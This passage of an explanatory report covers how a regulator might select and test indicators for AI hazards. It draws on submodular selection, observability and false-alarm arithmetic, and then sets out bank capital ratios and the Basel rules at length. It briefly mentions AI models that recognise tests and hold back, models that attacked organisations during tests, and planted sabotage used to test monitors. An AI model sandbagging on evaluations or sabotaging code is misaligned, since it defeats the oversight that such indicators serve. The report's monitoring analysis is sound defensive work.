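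The official should first set a minimum for validity and compare only the candidates that meet it. If she added up all the scores instead, an indicator that was cheap, fast and hard to manipulate could rank highest without tracking any hazard.

Two of the audit measures show how the other criteria can conflict. Suppose outside experts measure review quality by re-examining 50 approved changes a month, and find that the original reviewer missed a serious fault in five. The rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%, so the true rate could double from one month to the next without a clear signal. The measure takes 50 expert hours a month, but it is close to what the official cares about, and if she draws the sample herself, the company can't easily prepare for it. The ratio of agent-written changes to reviewers' capacity takes almost no effort to calculate and is available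 at once. But a high ratio only suggests that reviewers are overloaded, and a company could lower it by counting staff who rarely review anything.

Reliability is also different from validity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, rates six signals of how soon very capable AI might arrive. Language models largely drafted the report under human direction. It gives trends in computing power the highest rating for robustness, but warns that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. It gives the lowest rating to specific predicted dates, although they address the question directly. The ratings cover how consistent and independent each signal is, so an official could follow a highly rated signal and still learn little about the hazard that concerns her. The report recommends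 comparing several imperfect signals rather than looking for a single definitive one.

Using several indicators together only works if they go wrong for different reasons, which can't be judged by scoring each candidate separately. For instance, monitoring coverage and the time from alert to intervention may both come from the same logging system, so a fault there could make both figures wrong. Carlucci and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models that review code written by other language models, since the two may share blind spots.

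### An attempt at matching in finance

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, tried to match indicators to AI-related hazards in finance. It surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. The hazards came from its earlier work and included dependence on a few outside suppliers, AI systems all trading the same way, cyberattacks, and poor control over models. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), proposes indicators for each hazard, some direct and others proxies.

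Dependence on suppliers was the easiest hazard to match with indicators, partly because authorities already monitor outsourcing. The Financial Stability Board lists 22 indicators for it under five headings, and surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority supply figures for some of them. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, though firms rated only about 16% of these uses as highly material. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18%. Dependence is clearly growing, but the damage that a supplier's failure would cause is much less certain, because estimates of it rest on the firms' own ratings.

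Finding an indicator for correlated trading was much harder. No available indicator yet directly measures how AI models interact in a market or how they behave together in a stress test. One proxy is the number of firms that use the same pre-trained model, but a high number shows only that correlated trading is possible. The Financial Stability Board also cites a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages are useful because traders don't choose when they happen, but the evidence is more relevant to investors who consult a chatbot than to automated trading.

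The matching was difficult for several reasons. Most public data measure how many firms use AI, not how AI could harm the financial system. Authorities also collect reports on cyber incidents and suppliers, but they often can't tell what part AI played. Definitions vary, so when two firms modify a supplier's model, one may report it as the supplier's and the other as its own. To judge whether a service is critical, an authority has to understand how a firm would operate without it, which a questionnaire may not reveal. Fewer than half of the respondents collect data every year, and none collect it more often. The Financial Stability Board found it hard to identify any specific indicators for AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives.

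Its criteria for good data include relevance to the hazards, timeliness and low burden, which correspond to validity, delay and cost. It advises authorities to read several public sources together, but its criteria don't cover whether one indicator repeats another. As a result, each authority has to choose from a long list. One authority credited its very high response rate to a simple survey. Some members wanted to cut their surveys to a few high-value questions, but the list doesn't show which questions to use together.

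### Choosing the set

Suppose there are four hazards, A, B, C and D, and the official gives them weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for how much she wants to detect them. She has three candidate indicators:

| Indicator | Hazards covered | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 7 |
| 2 | A and C | 6 |
| 3 | B and D | 4 |

If she can use only one indicator, she should choose indicator 1. If she can use two, the best pair is 2 and 3, which covers everything and scores 10. Indicators 1 and 2 have the highest individual scores, but together they cover A twice and miss D, so they score 9. Because the best single indicator isn't in the best pair, she can't find that pair by ranking the indicators individually.

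She would also reach 9 by adding indicators one at a time. She would start with indicator 1, which contributes 7, and then choose indicator 2, which adds 2, over indicator 3, which adds only 1. Computer scientists call this method greedy because at each step she picks the indicator that adds the most and never revisits earlier choices.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) showed in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* that the greedy method finds a set worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best set of the same size if two conditions hold. First, adding an indicator must never reduce the value of a set. Second, returns must diminish, so that an indicator adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. A function with diminishing returns is called *submodular*. Coverage satisfies both conditions. Indicator 2, for example, is worth 6 alone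 but only 2 once indicator 1 is in place.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the best set has k indicators. Adding all of them to the current set would at least close the gap between its value and the best value. Because returns diminish, at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best value, and that fraction is always less than 1/e. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed to achieve at least 75% of the best value with two indicators and about 67% with five. The greedy pair in the example achieves 90%.

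*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that no fast method can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible score for sets of every size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Extra computing raises the guarantee for a set of fixed size. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) analyses a method that tries every possible starting choice and completes each one greedily. When the starting choice is a single indicator, the guarantee for a set of five rises from about 67% to about 75%.

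The New York official doesn't need these guarantees, because an ordinary computer can check all 658,008 sets once her staff have recorded which candidate covers which hazard. The greedy method is for much larger problems. In *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, Krause and colleagues (2008) used it to decide where to put sensors that detect contamination in drinking water. They showed that adding sensors brings diminishing returns for goals such as faster detection and fewer people drinking contaminated water, and they tested their method on a real water system with more than 21,000 possible locations.

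The official lacks reliable inputs. Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank their hazards because nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate how likely or severe each one is. The official can at least check whether her choice depends on the weights. In the example, indicators 2 and 3 remain the best pair under any positive weights because together they cover everything, whereas indicator 1 is the best single choice only if B matters more than C.

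Diminishing returns can also fail, because two indicators may be useful only in combination. An official may learn nothing about whether reviewers are overworked from the volume of agent-written code unless she also knows how many reviewers there are, and the number of reviewers is no more useful alone. A greedy search would give each indicator a value of zero and might never pick either. She can solve this by entering their ratio as a single candidate, but only if someone has noticed that the two should be combined.

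### What a few sensors can reveal

Coverage treats each reading separately, but a series of readings over time can reveal things that no single reading does. In control theory, a system is *observable* if its outputs over time are enough to work out its full internal state.

Suppose a company's backlog of unreviewed code changes grows by the same number every week. The state of this system consists of the backlog's size and its weekly growth. One indicator is enough to determine both if it measures the size. An official who sees a backlog of 400 one week and 460 the next can calculate that it grows by 60 a week. If she saw only the growth, she could never work out the size.

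Linear systems have an exact test for observability. Suppose the state is a list of n numbers x, which changes by x(t+1) = Ax(t), and the readings are y(t) = Cx(t). The system is observable if the stacked matrices C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ have rank n. For the backlog, A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Measuring the backlog gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent, so the rank is 2. Measuring the growth gives (0, 1) twice, so the rank is only 1.

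Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of complex systems*, developed a way to choose sensors for large nonlinear systems, where this test doesn't apply directly. They mapped which variables appear in which equations and grouped together variables that affect one another, directly or through others. Any group that affects nothing outside itself needs at least one sensor, because measuring other variables gives no information about it. In the biochemical reaction systems they studied, the sensors chosen this way were also enough to determine the system's full state. A few sensors can therefore be enough for a large system if its parts are closely connected. They also extended the method to cases where an observer wants to know only certain variables, which is closer to the official's position.

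She should be cautious about taking comfort from this result. In the coding company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, the developer, the agent, code review and monitoring all affect one another. If their diagram were a system of equations, those four would form one group, and a single sensor anywhere in it would meet the condition. But nobody has the equations, and an observer would need them to work out the system's state from the readings. Noise is a problem even in the simple case. If each count of the backlog could be wrong by up to 30, readings of 400 and 460 would be consistent with any growth from 0 to 120.

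### Why most alarms are false

Because dangerous periods are rare, even a good indicator can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of quarters are dangerous, and that an indicator raises an alarm in 90% of the dangerous quarters and 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 quarters, the 100 dangerous ones produce 90 alarms and the 9,900 safe ones produce 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, come from dangerous quarters.

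The official could wait until two indicators agree, or act when either one raises an alarm. The table compares these rules for indicators with the same error rates:

| Rule | Dangers caught, of 100 | False alarms, in 9,900 safe quarters | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both of two independent indicators | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Either of two independent indicators | 99 | 965 | 9% |
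| Both, when half of each one's false alarms have a shared cause | 81 | 254 | 24% |

If the official acts only when both measures raise an alarm, the share of alarms that are real rises to about 77%, but she misses 19% of the dangers instead of 10%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what she does after an alarm. If she only asks for documents, a single alarm is enough even though only 15% of them are real, because it raises the probability of danger fifteenfold. If she would halt a company's main product, she'll want more evidence. She can also take the cheap measure every quarter and the expensive one only when the cheap one raises an alarm, which happens in about 6% of quarters in this example.

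Most of the improvement disappears if the two indicators make the same mistakes. A faulty log or the launch of a new model might set off both at once. If such causes account for half of each indicator's false alarms, only 24% of double alarms are real. Even if they account for one false alarm in five, about 41% are real. Missed dangers can also share a cause. If a model recognises tests and holds back, every indicator based on those tests will probably miss the danger, and acting on either alarm will catch few dangers that one indicator alone would miss.

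The official can't learn these error rates from one company's data, because a dangerous quarter would come about once in 25 years. She would have to pool data from many developers, and even then she might see very few dangerous quarters.

### Testing on cases left out

A set of indicators chosen to cover a list of hazards will cover that list well, so the official can learn more by testing it on hazards she left off. Suppose she leaves hazard D off the list and finds that indicators 1 and 2 score 9, as do indicators 2 and 3. Only indicator 3 covers D, so testing both pairs on D favors 2 and 3. She then needs another case to test that pair, because she has already used D to choose it.

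Someone with 30 types of scenario from a hazard analysis could set six aside and choose indicators using the other 24. If the chosen indicators cover 22 of the 24 but only two of the six, they will probably miss many hazards that nobody has listed. The six should differ in kind from the 24. If the 24 already include scenarios about slow approvals, for example, setting aside six more of those would make the test too easy.

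Real incidents are better tests of indicators because no analyst invented them. Carlucci and colleagues modelled agents that write code for their own company, whereas Anthropic's models attacked three organisations during tests. Excessive permissions, one of the eight hazards Carlucci and colleagues list, might describe what went wrong. But code review quality and reviewers' workload would probably not have changed before the attacks, so indicators built around code review would have given no warning.

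Because real incidents are rare, the official could also ask a company to plant some. Developers already test their monitors by giving agents harmful tasks, such as sabotaging a code change. If a company planted twenty such changes and its reviewers approved eight, a good measure of review quality should show a failure rate of about 40%. If the measure stayed near 10%, she would know that it was missing the kind of fault the company had planted. She would still not know how well it detects faults that nobody thought to plant.

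## How capital ratios work in bank supervision

The New York official has few AI companies and few serious incidents on which to test her indicators. Bank supervisors have a much longer record. Thousands of American banks report their accounts every quarter in the same format, hundreds have failed, and supervisors have used capital ratios throughout. A capital ratio compares the losses a bank could absorb with the risks it has taken. It is quite good at identifying banks that will fail within a year, but that warning often comes too late to prevent losses.

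### What counts as capital

A bank pays for its assets partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its owners' money. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 96 to depositors and other lenders. Its capital is the difference, 4. If borrowers default on loans worth 3 and the bank recovers nothing, its assets fall to 97 and its capital to 1, but it can still repay everyone. If it lost more than 4, it couldn't. Because capital is the difference between what the bank has and what it owes, rather than cash set aside, its size depends on how the bank values its assets.

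Regulators sort capital by how reliably it absorbs losses. *Common equity Tier 1* consists mostly of ordinary shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. It takes losses first, and the bank never has to repay it. *Additional Tier 1* includes perpetual bonds that a bank can write down or convert into shares when it is in trouble. *Tier 2* includes long-term debt that ranks behind deposits and mainly protects depositors after a bank has failed.

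In their Bank of England speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) recall that investors lost confidence in capital other than equity during the financial crisis. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, responded by building its 2010 agreement, Basel III, around common equity. The standards have no legal force until countries adopt them.

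Countries can also differ on which losses reduce capital. Large regional banks in the US can currently exclude from capital most unrealised gains and losses on bonds they might sell. Regulators proposed in March 2026 to end this option over five years, according to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden*. The change would make reported capital respond sooner to a fall in bond prices but also vary more from quarter to quarter.

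### Risk weights and the two ratios

A bank with more assets, or riskier ones, needs more capital. To take account of both, regulators multiply each asset by a weight for its assumed riskiness and add up the results. The total is the bank's *risk-weighted assets* (RWA). Suppose the bank with assets of 100 holds the following:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
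| Government bonds | 40 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 35% | 14 |
| Company loans | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 34 |

The *capital ratio* is capital divided by RWA, which is 4/34, or 11.8%. The *leverage ratio* is capital divided by unweighted total exposure, which is 4/100, or 4%. Under Basel III, total exposure also includes some commitments that don't appear among a bank's assets, such as unused credit lines.

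The capital ratio depends on the rules as well as the bank. Existing US rules give a flat 50% weight to ordinary mortgages whose borrowers are keeping up their payments, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. With that weight, the bank's RWA would be 40 and its capital ratio 10%, although its assets and debts would be the same.

Government bonds have a weight of 0% because the government is assumed to repay. But a bond can lose value without a default, because investors pay less for old bonds when new ones offer higher interest. If interest rates rose by two percentage points, a typical portfolio of medium-term bonds would lose about 10% of its value. This bank would lose 4, which is all its capital. The capital ratio does not reflect this risk, because the bonds add nothing to RWA. The leverage ratio counts the bonds but treats them like any other asset. Losses on bonds helped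 bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

### Minimums, buffers and the surcharge

Basel III sets three minimum ratios, for common equity, for all Tier 1 capital and for total capital. A bank must meet all three, and the same common equity can count towards each. Banks also have to hold *buffers* of common equity above the minimums. The table shows the requirements for a bank with RWA of 34:

| Requirement | Percentage of RWA | Amount for the example bank |
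|---|---|---|
| Minimum common equity | 4.5% | 1.53 |
| Minimum Tier 1 capital | 6% | 2.04 |
| Minimum total capital | 8% | 2.72 |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Countercyclical buffer | 0 to 2.5% | 0 to 0.85 |
| Surcharge for globally important banks | 1 to 3.5% | 0.34 to 1.19 |

Suppose all of the bank's capital is common equity. It needs 8% of risk-weighted assets for the total minimum and 2.5% for the conservation buffer. Together these come to 10.5%, or 3.57, so its capital of 4 is enough. If the authorities raised the countercyclical buffer to its usual maximum, the bank would need 13%, or 4.42, and would fall short.

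The consequences of falling short depend on which requirement the bank misses. A bank that uses part of its buffers can stay open but must limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The further it falls into the buffers, the more of its earnings it must keep, from 40% at the top to 100% at the bottom. A bank below a minimum faces much more serious intervention. The buffers give supervisors a mild response to a modest decline and let a bank absorb some losses without immediately falling below a minimum.

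The surcharge applies to banks whose failure would do wide damage. The Basel Committee scores them on size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard it would be for others to take over their services. These indicators mostly measure the harm a failure would cause, whereas the capital ratio is evidence about how likely the bank is to fail. Two banks with identical balance sheets could therefore face different requirements.

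Basel III also sets a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, which for the example bank means capital of 3. The risk-weighted rules already require more than that, so the leverage minimum does not affect the bank. If its average risk weight fell from 34% to below about 29%, the leverage minimum would require more capital than the risk-weighted minimum of 10.5% of RWA. Which rule constrains a bank therefore depends on its average risk weight.

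### The countercyclical buffer and the credit gap

Banks' losses often follow years of rapid lending, during which few borrowers default and capital ratios look healthy. The countercyclical buffer is meant to make banks build up capital in those years and let them use it when losses arrive. The Basel Committee recommends an indicator for the whole economy, the *credit-to-GDP gap*, to help national authorities decide when to raise the buffer. The gap is the ratio of household and company debt to GDP, minus that ratio's long-run trend.

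The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% of RWA when the gap is 10 points or more. In between, the percentage is 2.5 × (gap − 2)/8, so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25%.

Authorities must consider the formula, but they can choose a different buffer if they have reasons. This freedom is justified because the gap can be misleading. Suppose debt is 150% of national income and a recession reduces income by 4%. The ratio rises to about 156% although nobody has borrowed more, and the gap widens by nearly as much. The formula could then call for a higher buffer just when banks need to use the one they have. A long boom also pulls the trend upwards, which makes later debt look normal.

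Discretion also has a drawback, because an authority can always find a reason to delay raising the buffer, particularly during a boom, when banks are profitable and borrowers are happy. Releasing the buffer is easier. The Bank of England cut the UK's buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, without waiting for the credit gap to fall.

### From a reading to an action

American law gives supervisors much less freedom once a bank's capital falls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Supervision* (1991) that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases it reviewed. Some banks had failed to correct problems they knew about, and others had repeatedly broken rules. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with troubled banks. Congress responded the same year with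 *prompt corrective action*, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital ratios and requires stronger measures in each lower category.

The table gives the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis, as listed in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011):

| Category | Total capital to RWA | Tier 1 capital to RWA | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
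| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

A bank has to pass all three tests to be well or adequately capitalised. In 2015, regulators raised the Tier 1 threshold to 8% for well capitalised banks and 6% for adequately capitalised ones, and added a test for common equity.

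The example bank shows why it matters to have more than one test. Its capital ratio of 11.8% alone would make it well capitalised, but its leverage ratio of 4% only just makes it adequately capitalised. A loss of 0.1 would reduce its leverage ratio to 3.9% and make it undercapitalised, and it would then have to submit a plan to restore its capital. After a loss of 3, its equity would be about 1% of its assets, and regulators would generally have to close it within 90 days. They could take longer only if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, both agreed and wrote down their reasons.

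Regulators still have some discretion. They can move a bank down a category if they find unsafe practices, though not into the lowest category, and they can make an undercapitalised bank dismiss managers. Another part of the 1991 law lets them act on poor management, excessive pay or bad assets before capital falls, but GAO noted that they had made little use of it.

### Prompt corrective action in the financial crisis

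At first the system seemed to work. The number of banks in the undercapitalised and lower categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. But GAO pointed out in 2007 that a strong economy had helped, and that capital is a lagging indicator.

The financial crisis then severely tested the capital categories. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Another 46 dissolved with little or no loss to the fund, and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period. The other 30, about 5%, were open and out of trouble.

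The capital ratios detected weak banks well. Only 25 banks failed without first entering one of the three lowest categories, so the ratios identified about 92% of the failures. Of the banks they identified, 47% failed within the period, compared with 15% of alarms that were real in the earlier example of an indicator for rare dangers. But the ratios often gave little warning, since nearly half of the failures came after the bank had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

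Reported capital was also too high. A bank that closes with equity worth 2% of its assets should be able to repay its depositors in full. Yet the 157 banks that failed in 2010 had combined assets of about $93 billion and cost the insurance fund an estimated $24 billion, or 26% of those assets. Some of that loss comes from closing a bank, since its assets can be worth less in a quick sale. But a loss this large suggests that many of the banks had been insolvent for some time while their accounts still showed capital.

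Much of the delay before a bank's capital ratio falls comes from the order in which trouble appears in its accounts. First, borrowers miss payments. The bank then sets money aside for the expected losses, which reduces its earnings. Capital falls only when the losses exceed what the bank earns, and managers who hope that borrowers will recover can postpone this.

Supervisors had earlier evidence. According to GAO, more than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a regulatory watch list, for more than a year on average. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or its capital fell below the threshold. Putting a bank on the watch list didn't require regulators to act, and the capital categories that did require action took effect late.

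GAO tested other indicators and found that measures of loan quality and liquidity (a bank's ability to meet withdrawals) helped predict failure. It recommended that regulators consider an additional trigger that would force early action. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted changes. The most popular ideas were adding a bank's risk profile to the categories, raising the thresholds, and adding a trigger such as loan quality. Regulators have since raised some thresholds, but the categories still depend on capital.

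Prompt corrective action may still have helped. As a share of assets, losses were about the same at failed banks that went through the process as at those that didn't, but the comparison is weak because the second group has only 25 banks, some of which failed through sudden withdrawals. Regulators told GAO that the rules encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. Banks that raised capital early enough to avoid the lower categories wouldn't appear among the 569.

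### Capital within a wider rating

Capital is only one of six components in the CAMELS rating that US supervisors give a bank. The others are asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners visit the bank, score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give a composite score on the same scale. A composite of 4 or 5 puts the bank on the FDIC's list of problem banks, which grew from 53 banks in early 2007 to 860 in September 2010.

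The other components cover much of what the capital ratio leaves out. The example bank could score well for capital and badly for sensitivity to market risk, because a rise in interest rates could make it insolvent. Asset quality and earnings should deteriorate before capital does. Examiners also see things that the bank's published accounts don't show, such as whether its managers understand the risks they are taking.

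This kind of rating is slower and harder to check than a ratio. Two examiners can disagree about whether management deserves a 2 or a 3, and a bank can dispute the score. Between visits, supervisors monitor banks through quarterly accounts that the banks prepare themselves. A bank can also deteriorate so quickly that it fails before supervisors have taken the usual steps of lowering its rating, making an informal agreement with it and issuing a formal order.

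### How well the ratios predict failure

In *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (2000), Estrella, Park and Peristiani, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested the ratios on FDIC-insured commercial banks from 1989 to 1993. They excluded acquired banks and counted each remaining bank once for every year it was in business. This gave 628 failures and 43,643 cases in which a bank survived the year.

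The leverage ratio separated the two groups sharply. More than 80% of banks with a negative ratio failed within a year, compared with 4.7% of those between 4% and 5%, and about 0.1% of those between 7% and 8%. The table uses their counts to show what would have happened at two possible thresholds:

| Threshold for the leverage ratio | Failures caught, of 628 | False alarms, of 43,643 | Share of alarms that were real |
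|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 421 (67%) | 208 (0.5%) | 67% |
| 5% | 573 (91%) | 1,397 (3.2%) | 29% |

Closing every bank with a capital ratio below 5% would have closed more than two healthy banks for each one that was about to fail, but inspecting them all would have been reasonable. A supervisor can therefore use one indicator with two thresholds, a higher one that leads to inspection and a lower one that leads to closure, which is roughly how prompt corrective action works.

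Part of this accuracy is built in, because regulators close banks whose capital has run out. It is less impressive to predict the closure of a bank with no capital than to predict which well-capitalised bank will get into trouble. The results for longer periods are more informative, and they also differ between the ratios. Estrella and colleagues compared the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio with a third measure, capital divided by gross revenue. Revenue makes a crude adjustment for risk, since banks usually charge more for riskier loans. The table shows the percentage of failures each ratio would have missed if supervisors had singled out the 5% of banks with the lowest values:

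| Ratio | Failures missed, within one year | Failures missed, between one and two years |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 8.1% | 33.5% |
| Capital to gross revenue | 8.4% | 33.3% |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 8.3% | 29.0% |

Risk weights did not improve predictions of bank failure within one year. They helped a little for the following year, and in a separate analysis that followed banks for up to six years, the risk-weighted ratio had more explanatory power than either simple ratio. Estrella and colleagues suggest that differences in risk take time to show. A loan that is very likely to default within three years may still be unlikely to default next month. They concluded that the simple ratios were useful as early triggers that are easy to calculate, alongside more sophisticated measures.

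Capital ratios are less useful the further ahead a supervisor looks. Estrella and colleagues cite earlier work by Peek and Rosengren, who found that most banks that failed in New England between 1989 and 1993 had been well capitalised two years earlier.

Haldane and Madouros repeated the comparison with data from the financial crisis. Their sample was about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with assets above $100 billion at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 failed, meaning that they went into resolution or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of the failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly, but the failed banks' leverage ratios were lower by an average of 1.2 percentage points, which was significant at the 1% level. The market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets did even better, with about ten times the explanatory power of the risk-weighted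 ratio.

The order was reversed in a second sample of about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure at the 1% level, while the leverage ratio wasn't significant even at 10%. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, so some may have met it while buying riskier assets, which only the weighted ratio would reveal. Risk weights may also work better for simple banks. The contrast between the samples may also partly reflect the difference between fixed and modelled weights, because small American banks took their weights from the rulebook while large banks elsewhere often used their own models.

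They also used the American sample to study how many indicators a supervisor should combine. They estimated a model with five indicators, one for each part of CAMELS except market risk, on randomly chosen banks and used it to predict failures among other banks. When they estimated it on 100 banks, it did worse than each of the five indicators alone, and even worse than a rule that gave every bank the same probability of failure. With 1,000 banks it did better than that rule but still worse than a single measure of liquidity. A model with more indicators has more numbers to estimate, and in a small sample those estimates reflect chance patterns that don't hold for other banks.

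This is a warning for anyone who plans to combine indicators statistically without much data, and an AI supervisor would have data on far fewer than 100 companies. But it isn't a fair test of CAMELS as examiners use it. Haldane and Madouros measured management quality by a bank's cost-to-income ratio, which is a poor substitute for talking to the managers. Their results for large banks also come from one crisis and 37 failures.

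### The case for risk weights

An unweighted ratio rewards banks for taking risks. If a bank must hold capital of 4 for every 100 of assets whatever they are, it will tend to choose the assets that pay most, and those are usually the riskiest. Estrella and colleagues expected banks under pressure from a leverage requirement to cut safe assets such as government bonds first, because they are easy to sell. The table shows what happens to the two ratios if the example bank changes its assets:

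| Bonds, mortgages, company loans | RWA | Capital ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 20 | 34 | 11.8% | 4% |
| 0, 40, 60 | 74 | 5.4% | 4% |
| 60, 40, 0 | 14 | 28.6% | 4% |

The leverage ratio can't distinguish between these banks. Risk weights let the capital ratio correctly pick out the bank that swapped its bonds for company loans, whose ratio would now be below the 8% minimum for total capital. But the capital ratio is misleading when the risk weights are wrong. The bank with the best capital ratio has 60 in bonds, and a fall of less than 7% in their value would wipe out its capital.

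Haldane and Madouros accepted that a leverage requirement becomes less useful as banks adjust to it, as Goodhart's law predicts. They thought the evidence could justify making the leverage ratio the main rule for the largest banks, but they recommended giving it and the risk-weighted capital ratio more equal weight. A bank that shifted into riskier assets to satisfy the leverage ratio would then need more capital under the risk-weighted one. They also argued that a 3% leverage requirement was too low. Among the largest banks, a ratio of about 4% would have given the best balance between missed failures and false alarms, and guarding against failure in the global financial crisis would have taken more than 7%.

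### Banks' own models

The Basel Committee's original 1988 agreement had five risk weights, from 0% to 100%, and a bank could calculate its ratio by hand. Critics objected that the categories were too broad, since a loan to a stable company had the same weight as a loan to a struggling one. Banks also exploited the categories by choosing the riskiest assets within each. In 1996 the Committee let banks use their own models for trading risks, and in 2004 its second agreement, Basel II, extended this to loans.

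A bank with permission to use its own models estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Under the advanced version of the rules, it also estimates what share of the loan it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at that point. The simpler version sets those two figures for loans to companies, banks and governments. The Committee's formula then turns the figures into a risk weight. The weight is proportional to the share lost, so a bank on the advanced version that estimates a loss of 30% instead of 45% reduces the weight by a third.

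Suppose the example bank's models give its mortgages a weight of 15% and its company loans 60%. Its RWA falls from 34 to 18, and its capital ratio rises from 11.8% to 22.2%, without any change in its assets or capital. The models could be right, since the bank knows its borrowers better than the people who wrote the rulebook do. But the bank also gains from low estimates, because it can then lend more with the same capital. Basel II deliberately encouraged banks to use their own models. According to Haldane and Madouros, the Committee designed the modelled requirements to be lower so that banks would invest in better risk management.

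Supervisors have trouble checking the results of banks' models. A large bank's models could contain thousands of estimated numbers for its loans, and millions once its trading is included, while a typical model of loan losses might draw on only 20 to 30 years of data. Default rates for safe borrowers are particularly hard to check. If a bank had lent to 100 governments and large companies for ten years without a default, and treated each year as independent, its record would be consistent with a true annual default rate of either 0.03% or 0.3%.

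The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) examined how much the models affected risk weights. Among 67 banks, the average risk weight for loans and similar assets ranged from 11% to 62%. At 11%, a bank could meet a requirement of 10.5% of RWA with capital equal to only about 1.2% of its exposures, so the 3% leverage minimum would require more capital. Across a larger group of more than 100 banks, up to three quarters of the variation came from real differences in assets, as regulators had intended. The rest came from differences in how banks and national supervisors applied the rules.

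To separate the two causes, the Committee asked 32 large banks to rate the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. The Committee then calculated how much these differences would change a capital ratio of 10%. The change was less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks. For the most extreme banks it was as much as two points in either direction, so two banks with the same assets and capital could report ratios of 8% and 12%.

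These figures are rough because the Committee assumed that each bank's treatment of the shared borrowers was typical of its other loans of that kind. They also don't show that banks manipulated their models. Some banks were more cautious than their peers, and honest analysts with little data will disagree. But the comparison measured each bank against the median bank, so it would have found no problem if every bank had set its estimates too low by the same proportion. The press release for the Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) announced a follow-up with 35 banks, which extended the work to retail and small-business loans.

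### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how far a bank's models can reduce its requirements. Under the *output floor*, the bank calculates its RWA with the models and again with the standard weights, and the RWA it uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard figure. The example bank's standard RWA is 34, so the floor is 24.65. Its modelled RWA is only 18, so it would have to use 24.65, which would lower its capital ratio from 22.2% to 16.2%.

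The floor stops optimistic models from raising a bank's ratio more than about 38% above the standard figure, and supervisors don't have to find the faulty estimate. But banks can still gain up to that limit, and any mistakes in the standard weights carry over to the floor. The example bank's government bonds have zero weight in both calculations, so the floor does not protect against the danger from rising interest rates.

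The US already has a stricter limit for its largest banks, which must calculate their ratios using both standard weights and their own models, then use the less favourable result. On 19 March 2026, regulators proposed replacing this with a single calculation that uses standard weights and drops banks' own models for credit risk. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), from late July, still described the changes as proposed rules. The Federal Reserve has separately proposed to recalculate the surcharge for globally important banks.

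The proposals would also lower the common equity requirement for the largest banks, by up to 4.8% according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* and by 2.4% according to Mondaq. The estimates may cover different parts of the package. Both are percentages of the current requirement, so a requirement of 10% of RWA would fall to about 9.5% under the higher estimate.

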